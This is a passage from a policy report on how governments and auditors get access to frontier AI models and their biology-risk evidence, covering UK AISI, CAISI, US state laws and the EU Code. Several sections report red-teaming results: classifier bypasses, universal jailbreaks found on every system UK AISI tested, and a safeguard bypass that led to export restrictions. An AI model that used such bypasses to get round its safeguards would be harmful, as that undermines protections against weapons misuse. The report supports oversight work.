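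American pressure therefore probably helps explain Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's launch post is consistent with that. But the official's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of Astra, which UK AISI tested in the same week. The US may have finished with Astra sooner, or the request may have come after Astra had gone to Britain. Anthropic also had a particular reason for caution, because in June the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national.

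The White House request affected at least three more models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test them, though neither company had confirmed this by publication.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision, so companies could again give Britain early access. A Reuters account of the story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), included no immediate comment from Trump or either company. Two days later a Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with UK AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major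 new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, according to a minister and Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not, given the White House request |
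| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not established |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | Not established |

The reversal removed an obstacle to sharing but did not require anyone to share, so it does not establish what happened with the November models. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote that the company valued its work with UK AISI and looked forward to continuing it. The letter confirms a working relationship but does not show which models the institute has.

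### Time and model versions

Even a tester with good access has little time. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an early Claude model and an OpenAI model, and cautioned in both published reports that their time and resources had been limited. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said later that month that the process did not exist yet.

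Thirty days would be enough for automated tests and several rounds of questions from experts. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 for 22 days before release and produced preliminary findings within four days. A laboratory trial would take longer, because testers have to recruit participants, train them in safety and wait for experiments to finish. Governments can run such trials on older models, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 12 weeks and its successor after ten.

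The order in which governments test also affects how much time each one gets. If a company shares a model 30 days before release and the US tests it for the first three weeks, UK AISI has nine days. If the US needs the whole month, UK AISI can't start until the model is public. A "US first" policy can therefore prevent UK AISI from testing a model before release, even if no one formally refuses it access.

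Testers also often work on an unfinished model. Anthropic gave the institutes access at various stages of development, including to early versions of its filters. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the results may not hold for the product customers get. SecureBio faced this problem with GPT-6.2, when OpenAI replaced a variant during testing. Giving testers successive versions, as Anthropic does, reduces that risk.

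### Control, confidentiality and nationality

The institutes generally use a model without having a copy of it. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic runs outside evaluations through an API, which lets a tester send requests to the company's computers and receive answers. The company checks each user individually and, when the tester is eligible, does not store the content of the exchanges. This protects the model from theft and keeps the tester's questions private from the company. It also means Anthropic can end the access at any time, or a government can order it to.

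The US government gave such an order on 12 June 2026, covering any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to comply. The published wording makes no exception for allied governments, but it's unclear whether UK AISI lost its access. The Next Web describes the restrictions as temporary and reports that Washington lifted those on Fable 5 in July.

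Nationality can therefore matter as much as security clearance. A British tester with the UK's highest clearance may still be a foreign national under an American export rule. Within the institutes, the sensitive documents may reach only a few people. Anthropic's phrase "trusted government red-teamers" suggests some selection, though the company doesn't explain how it chose them.

Confidentiality limits what the public learns about what the institutes receive. In his January answer, Narayan said that UK AISI aims to publish results where it can. If it publishes nothing about a model's biology risk, it may not have had the model, may have had it without testing biology, or may have found something too sensitive to publish. The government has refused to give a running commentary, but ministers and officials named Mythos, Fable and Astra when they wanted to show that Britain had good access.

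### Passing findings to others

An institute may not be free to share important findings with another government. When the US institute announced its first agreements in 2024, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, so at that time the two expected to share at least some findings. The White House's September 2026 request concerned the models themselves and didn't settle whether CAISI could send UK AISI its results on a model the British had not seen.

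Other governments have had to arrange their own access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA would have had less need to negotiate separately if an institute shared its findings freely with allies, although a tester may reasonably want to run its own tests.

Even for a public body, company documents can be harder to get than access to models. In November 2026 the Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the redacted text was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard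 to verify.

The refusal shows that Anthropic will withhold a full document from an official body in an allied country. The report is about AI research, though, and a parliamentary committee has no role in testing models, so UK AISI may still have Anthropic's biology documents. In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the text, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

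## What does the law require companies to disclose or hand over?

Companies share models and documents with CAISI and UK AISI voluntarily, but some other disclosures are now compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with its AI Act. Only the EU code has companies give an authority a nearly complete account of their biology tests. The state laws require a public summary and let companies keep the unredacted text in their own files.

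### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its disclosure duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general AI model. This resembles the idea of uplift, except that the law compares information, while the companies' tests usually compare people's performance.

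A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card, so the card's biology section is now partly a legal disclosure.

The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. Companies don't have to report the number of questions, the elicitation methods or the uncertainty around a score, and the law encourages but does not require them to follow best practice. A card could therefore comply while meeting few of the STREAM criteria.

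A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. The duty to describe redactions covers system cards, whereas Anthropic's own promise to disclose them covers only its risk reports. But a company that writes a short summary has nothing to redact. For example, OpenAI may have met the duty to summarise without cutting any text when it published only an overall verdict from its two pandemic experts.

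Nobody outside the company automatically receives the unredacted version. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a company for civil penalties under the disclosure rules. The Attorney General could presumably demand the unredacted version in such a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

The only regular confidential filing covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, such as a model evading oversight. A large developer sends a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They probably reveal little about how much a released model could help a customer with biology, but they may give the state an early sign of a powerful unreleased model.

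Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most types of incident covered by the definition must involve actual harm. The long gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters on its contractor platforms probably would not have qualified, because the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

Two other provisions could expose withheld information. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, including one that they know a redaction hides.

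Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as still voluntary. The legal duty to follow a published framework therefore seems to apply to the compliance framework but not to the policy's promises about risk reports and outside reviews.

### New York's RAISE Act

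New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The redaction rules are also nearly word-for-word the same. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe the company's practices "in detail".

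The confidential summaries of internal-use risk go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original act, requires these summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may share them with other government bodies. It can also consider new reporting requirements through regulation, so New York might be able to ask for more of the biology evidence without passing another law.

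The original act would have given officials more information than the version that replaced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that it would have required companies to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, and to commission an annual independent audit. The replacement text has neither requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the change of overseer to an effort to match California. Because a protocol describes procedures, officials might not have seen test transcripts, but they could have compared the public version of the protocol with the unredacted one.

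### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois is the first state to require an audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Its rules on public summaries and redactions closely follow California's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

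The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and whether its internal controls work, not whether a model is below a biology threshold. The rules under audit include the ban on misleading statements and the limits on redaction, so a thorough auditor would have to compare the public card with the full text and ask whether each cut was necessary.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If these officials ask to see the report, the company may still redact it, so the private auditor can see more than the state can.

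### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, the regulator gets much more information than the public. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they place a model on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the relevant part of the code, lets them redact the report only where national security laws require it. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version first.

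The Model Report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be acceptable. It must give all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe how the company ran and scored the tests, elicited the model's abilities and compared it with humans. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

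These requirements closely match the three gaps that Reed and colleagues highlighted in the public reports of spring 2025. A company's system card can omit example questions, a full account of elicitation and the concrete conditions that would change the verdict, but the company would still have to give EU regulators something close to them.

Five samples can easily miss dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in ten, five random samples have a 59% chance of containing none of those answers, compared with about 4% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a company must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

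The Code requires companies to publish much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and, unlike California's law, the Code does not require them to mark what they removed.

The national security exception could matter in biology. It covers the laws a company is subject to, which for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google include American ones. If the US government restricted a finding about weapons, the report to the AI Office might omit the information the office most needed.

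A Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the EU market. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so it may not have owed a report on that version. But Fable 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, went on general release. The Code requires a company to compare a model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in the EU, its report should therefore cover much of what Mythos 5.1 can do.

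### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories of the Code, and xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which is not listed, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

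The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now request information, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for violating the disclosure rules is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

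The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the office's "first tool of choice" and reports that the office has received information from companies since 2025. The Commission does not list the Model Reports it holds, so outsiders cannot check whether it has one for a particular model.

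| Rules | What the public gets | What stays restricted | Who receives it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions described | Summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
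| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of internal-use risk; unredacted documents | The state emergency agency gets the summaries; the auditor gets the documents | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU Code | A summary of the Model Report, if necessary for safety | The full Model Report | The AI Office | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

### Who can judge the biology

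The state recipients are emergency managers, financial regulators and lawyers, and none of the three state laws requires their offices to employ biologists. Illinois requires its auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but not specifically in biology. An auditor could therefore be well qualified to check a company's procedures but unable to tell whether a model's answer to a virology question was dangerous.

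The AI Office has more scientific support. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a panel of 60 independent AI experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford's computer science department, but no biologists. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and cited UK AISI as a model for recruiting technical experts. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can also commission independent evaluations, including access to a model's source code, so it could hire the biological expertise it lacks.

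The Code also relies on outside evaluators, who must have "significant domain expertise" in the risk they test. For biological weapons, that should mean biologists. A company does not need them if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests, as an example rather than a fixed minimum. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 for about 16 working days before the model's release.

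CAISI and UK AISI have both tested models for biology risk, but they could receive information under these laws only indirectly. California officials may forward incident reports to the federal government. New York officials may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other "governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include CAISI. The EU must keep what companies send confidential, so UK AISI cannot expect a copy.

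The state laws at least do not discourage voluntary testing. Giving someone access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company can give CAISI an unreleased model without having to publish a transparency report. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a company and a federal body. A binding agreement with CAISI to keep a finding secret could therefore override the state's disclosure rules.

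### Proposals for compulsory outside testing

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposed stronger rules. Developers above certain sizes would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, publish system cards, and issue a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

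Under Anthropic's proposal to lawmakers, an outside evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models, and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review covering the risk from biological weapons and whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's own policy does not trigger an outside review for a biology finding alone, so the company was asking lawmakers to require more of it than it had promised.

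Under the framework, the public version should also let readers "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the information. None of the existing laws contains such a test. It would be hard to enforce without the evaluator, because nobody who sees only the public version can tell whether the hidden evidence would change the conclusion.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are not yet enough mature evaluators and that companies might look for a lenient one. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a government body might eventually do the evaluations itself. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, though the framework doesn't name it.

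Anthropic leaves open how much power the government should have to block a dangerous model. Under one option, an agency could block a model only for listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, not on its own assessment. Officials who read the full evidence and disagreed with both the company and the evaluator could not stop the release.

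In an essay published with the framework, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and make testing compulsory. OpenAI had published a governance proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised that proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure the risks or who would assess them.

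Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

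The objection has some merit because large companies can afford compliance more easily. If reports and evaluators cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Established companies also have the staff to help write the standards that later entrants must meet.

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small start-up would be exempt, though a well-funded newcomer could face the full obligations before it had many customers. But exempting small companies leaves a safety gap, since a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further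 legislation.

The objection is stronger against a power to block models than against a duty to disclose evidence. A regulator that can stop a release can keep a competitor out of the market, especially if established companies influenced its standards. A rule that requires the largest developers to show their biology results to an independent evaluator gives them little protection from competition, provided the evaluator keeps trade secrets confidential and the rule exempts companies too small to afford compliance.

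## Has government access changed a model, a release or a public judgement?

Government testers have led companies to change their safeguards, and the US government has interrupted one release and narrowed another. But no published case shows either institute changing its verdict on a model's biology risk after seeing non-public evidence.

### What would count as evidence

To show that fuller access changed a judgement, a reader would have to judge the same model on the same question before and after seeing the restricted material, and name that material as the reason for any change. Suppose UK AISI read a system card and was 80% confident that the model fell short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. If reading the transcripts then lowered its confidence to 50%, access would have changed its judgement. A rise to 95% would also matter, because it would show that the public version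 had been too cautious.

Each condition rules out another explanation. A newer model may get a different verdict because it is more capable. Answers to different questions can differ without conflicting. For example, a model may know a lot of virology and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. If nobody names the cause, the reader may have been reacting to something else, such as a new attack or a change of government policy.

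The government institutes rarely have a chance to judge a model's biology risks from the public system card alone. They usually test a model before its release, and the card comes out on the day of release, so they have already formed a view by then. They also publish little about the biology risks of named models.

Companies choose which episodes to report. They have much more reason to describe a weakness that testers found and they fixed, which makes them look responsible, than a dispute in which they overruled the testers. The published cases are therefore likely to make the relationship look more productive than it is. Frequent releases also make the effect of government access harder to judge, since a company may replace a model before anyone has finished reassessing it.

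A changed safeguard or a delayed release is easier to observe than a change in someone's estimate of the biology risk. Either can show that access had an effect, but not whether anyone's estimate changed.

### Changes to safeguards

The best evidence concerns the classifiers that screen requests and answers. In its September 2025 account, Anthropic reported that government testers had found weaknesses in its classifiers, some before a model's release and some after. The company patched several of them. One finding led it to restructure the safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would have left similar weaknesses open. In its own account that month, OpenAI also described fixing weaknesses that the two institutes had reported.

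These accounts identify the finding and the change that followed, and a company has no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own product. But they don't show how much safer the products became. Anthropic didn't give measurements of its filters before and after the fixes, and its own staff or paid outsiders might have found some of the same weaknesses later.

The testers found the flaws by working with models and safeguards, which is different from reading a fuller risk report. Anthropic says internal documents let the testers concentrate on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", but it does not attribute any discovery to its own analysis of biology risk. The fixes it describes changed what a user could get out of a model but left the model's underlying knowledge the same.

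Anthropic came closest to describing a changed judgement when it said the institutes had identified where its threat models might need more evidence. It did not say whether it then gathered that evidence or changed its conclusions.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The result is old and the model is weak by current standards, but the tests allow a rare comparison between a government's biology findings and a company's on the same model.

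US AISI's biology results are public, but UK AISI's are not. The institutes' joint summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, states that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". UK AISI did publish its cybersecurity results, including the model's success rates on 47 challenges.

The American institute used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, for a total of 1,166 questions. For two categories it gave the model a programming tool with standard biology software, because the human experts could also use outside tools. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI gives the results.

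| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Did the model have the tool? | Model compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Yes | Slightly better |
| Cloning procedures | 33 | Yes | Significantly weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | No | Significantly weaker |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | No | Significantly weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | No | Similar |

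The cloning result is the least precise because it rests on only 33 questions. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the standard error is roughly 9 percentage points with 33 questions, compared with 2 points with 600. The institute saw no clear benefit from the tool on the cloning questions, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

Anthropic said at the release that its own tests for catastrophic risks supported keeping the model under ASL-2, the ordinary protections that preceded ASL-3. The American account differed in detail and in the question it addressed, but its results are compatible with that decision.

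That agreement only weakly supports Anthropic's verdict, because the American institute tested ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had also given Anthropic their initial findings before the release, so the company may have taken them into account in its verdict. If a government tester did disagree with Anthropic about biology, that could be in the unpublished British results.

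One finding resembles a changed judgement. Without the programming tool, the model did significantly worse than human experts on the sequence questions, but with the tool it did slightly better than they did. The model and the questions stayed the same, and the cause of the difference is clear. The testers changed the result through elicitation, which required access to the model and some skill in using it, but no confidential document from Anthropic.

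### The export restriction of June 2026

A US government order on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. This had a far larger effect on a release than any known test by the institutes. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to a Bloomberg report on his letter carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

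Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, even though the US government, UK AISI and others had attacked the model before its launch.

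Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. The company had a strong interest in making the finding look minor, but other researchers could check the comparison because those models were already on the market.

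The government described its reasons differently. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

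Kessler's answer suggests that a CAISI assessment may have contributed to the order, but he did not identify one or say what it contained. Anthropic later said that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards at launch and after an update, and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This makes Kessler's answer harder to interpret. CAISI could still have been worried about what the model could do if somebody got past the safeguards, or it could have revised its view during June. Outsiders cannot tell without the assessment.

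### Did biology play a part?

Nothing published about the order indicates that biology was a reason for it. The Amazon report and the safeguard that Anthropic updated in response were both about software.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the other covers the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The briefing does not list the export regulations' separate section on chemical and biological weapons as a ground.

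This doesn't rule out biology entirely, since the first ground is broad enough to cover almost any danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not even explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department which legal powers it was relying on and whether it had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, so the government skipped a step at which weapons specialists might have raised biology.

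### How the restriction ended

The Commerce Department loosened the order on 26 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5. Axios (2026) reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* that Lutnick's letter allowing this described Anthropic's work with the government as having "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

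Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Iowa Public Radio's *Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are back on the market* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the company had also "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". The government's intervention therefore changed the models' availability and one of their safeguards but, as far as the public accounts show, not the underlying model.

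This case comes closest of all the known cases to meeting the conditions for a changed judgement. The government allowed the launch, then restricted the model after receiving new evidence. But it had not published a first assessment, and the new evidence came from another company's researchers after the launch. The case shows that officials will act on a finding about safeguards, but not what they would do after reading a company's full biology evidence.

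The restriction also increased what the US government can expect to receive. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat intelligence reports, and computing power for government tests. These promises do not include unredacted risk reports.

OpenAI's release in the same week is a more direct example of access affecting a release. Mayer Brown describes a developer that showed the government what its new models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that a new OpenAI model had a limited release that day. The developer linked the arrangement to the government's work on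 cybersecurity, so this case isn't evidence about biology either.

### Anthropic's limits on biology questions

Anthropic itself decided to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which was the most visible biology restriction of the summer. In August, it explained that its capability assessments had shown the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' public 2026 threat assessment, in which the agencies warned of novel biological threats and of states that probably still have weapons programmes. It did not name any finding by CAISI or UK AISI as a reason.

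On 7 August Anthropic loosened the blocks, which switch a user who triggers one to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced these switches for biology by about 85%. Most everyday questions about health and education now reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic says it consulted experts inside and outside the company about the new rules, but it does not name the experts.

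The institutes may have influenced these decisions, since a company might not disclose a sensitive biology finding. But Anthropic's stated reasons are enough to explain the blocks without assuming a hidden government finding.

The US government has had a clearer influence on which biologists can use the less restricted models. Anthropic says it developed a verification programme with officials, and Jones reported that the programme had enrolled its first participants by September. Officials could have helped design it using only general knowledge of the risks, so their involvement does not show that restricted test results changed anyone's mind.

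### What the British institute tells the public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its restricted findings by combining results from many models and leaving out the models' names. The main example is its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

| Test | Comparison | Result for the models |
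|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | Up to 60% higher than the experts |
| Questions about failed biology experiments | Experts scored 44% | Almost 90% higher than the experts |
| Laboratory problems shown in images | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Ahead of the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |
| Non-experts writing a virology protocol | People with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |

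The first two results are relative to the experts' scores. The experts scored 38%, and a score 60% higher than that is about 61%, so the best model still missed roughly four in ten marks. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts on the same kind of question.

The last result is more relevant to uplift than the question sets are because it comes from a trial with people. The range given, 2.8 to 7.9, is probably its 95% confidence interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the odds ratio is easy to misread because it doesn't give the success rate in either group. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with a model. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean 82%.

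UK AISI also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. More motivated participants may have both used the model more and succeeded more often. Active Site's laboratory study from the same year found no clear advantage for novices with a model, so the evidence on practical work is less settled than the evidence on written answers. UK AISI also found a definite weakness in designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. Models could look up the DNA sequences needed but struggled to complete the whole design.

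These findings support a broad public judgement that models have overtaken experts on many written biology tasks, but not a judgement about Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The institute says it aims to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

### What pooling hides

Many of the graphs show only the best score any model had achieved by a given date. They would look the same whether three companies' newest models scored 61%, 60% and 59% on a test or 61%, 40% and 25%. In the first case the ability is widespread, while in the second one company's safeguards matter far more than the others'. A new model that scores below the record also leaves the line unchanged, so readers cannot see whether a developer has reduced a dangerous ability.

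Pooling also prevents readers from checking a system card, because they cannot tell whether the developer of the model that beat the experts by 60% had placed it below a capability threshold. The UK AI Security Institute says it assesses models against companies' own risk thresholds. Those assessments would show directly whether a government that has tested a model agrees with its developer, but the report does not include them.

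The safeguard results have the same limitation. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. For biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. That is progress, but some recent systems still fell to basic attacks that anyone could find, and the public does not learn which systems these were.

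Naming a system before its weakness is fixed would direct attackers to the easiest target, and companies might cooperate less with UK AISI if it ranked them. But once a company has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model, the institute could name the system without describing the attack. Readers could then compare the institute's findings with the developer's claims.

UK AISI's later ReproBAIT study gives more detail about its methods, but it tests only whether AI agents can rebuild biological software, not whether a company's overall conclusion about biology risk was right.

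Restricted findings may also reach the public through the security services. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, set up an AI threat centre in 2026 that draws on UK AISI's work. On 13 October, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, but said the outcome he feared had not yet happened. Unpublished tests may have informed that warning. The article's evidence on what models can do came from the December 2025 findings, which covered only models at least a year old.

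## Do outside reviewers who see more reach different conclusions?

METR reviewed two Anthropic documents in 2026 with access to unpublished material. It agreed with the company's overall verdict both times, but found many of the arguments weak, and in one case judged the report's evidence inadequate to support the verdict. Neither review is about biology. Anthropic itself made the clearest change to a published biology rating, after finding a failure it had not known about when it wrote its earlier report.

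### Anthropic's rules for outside review

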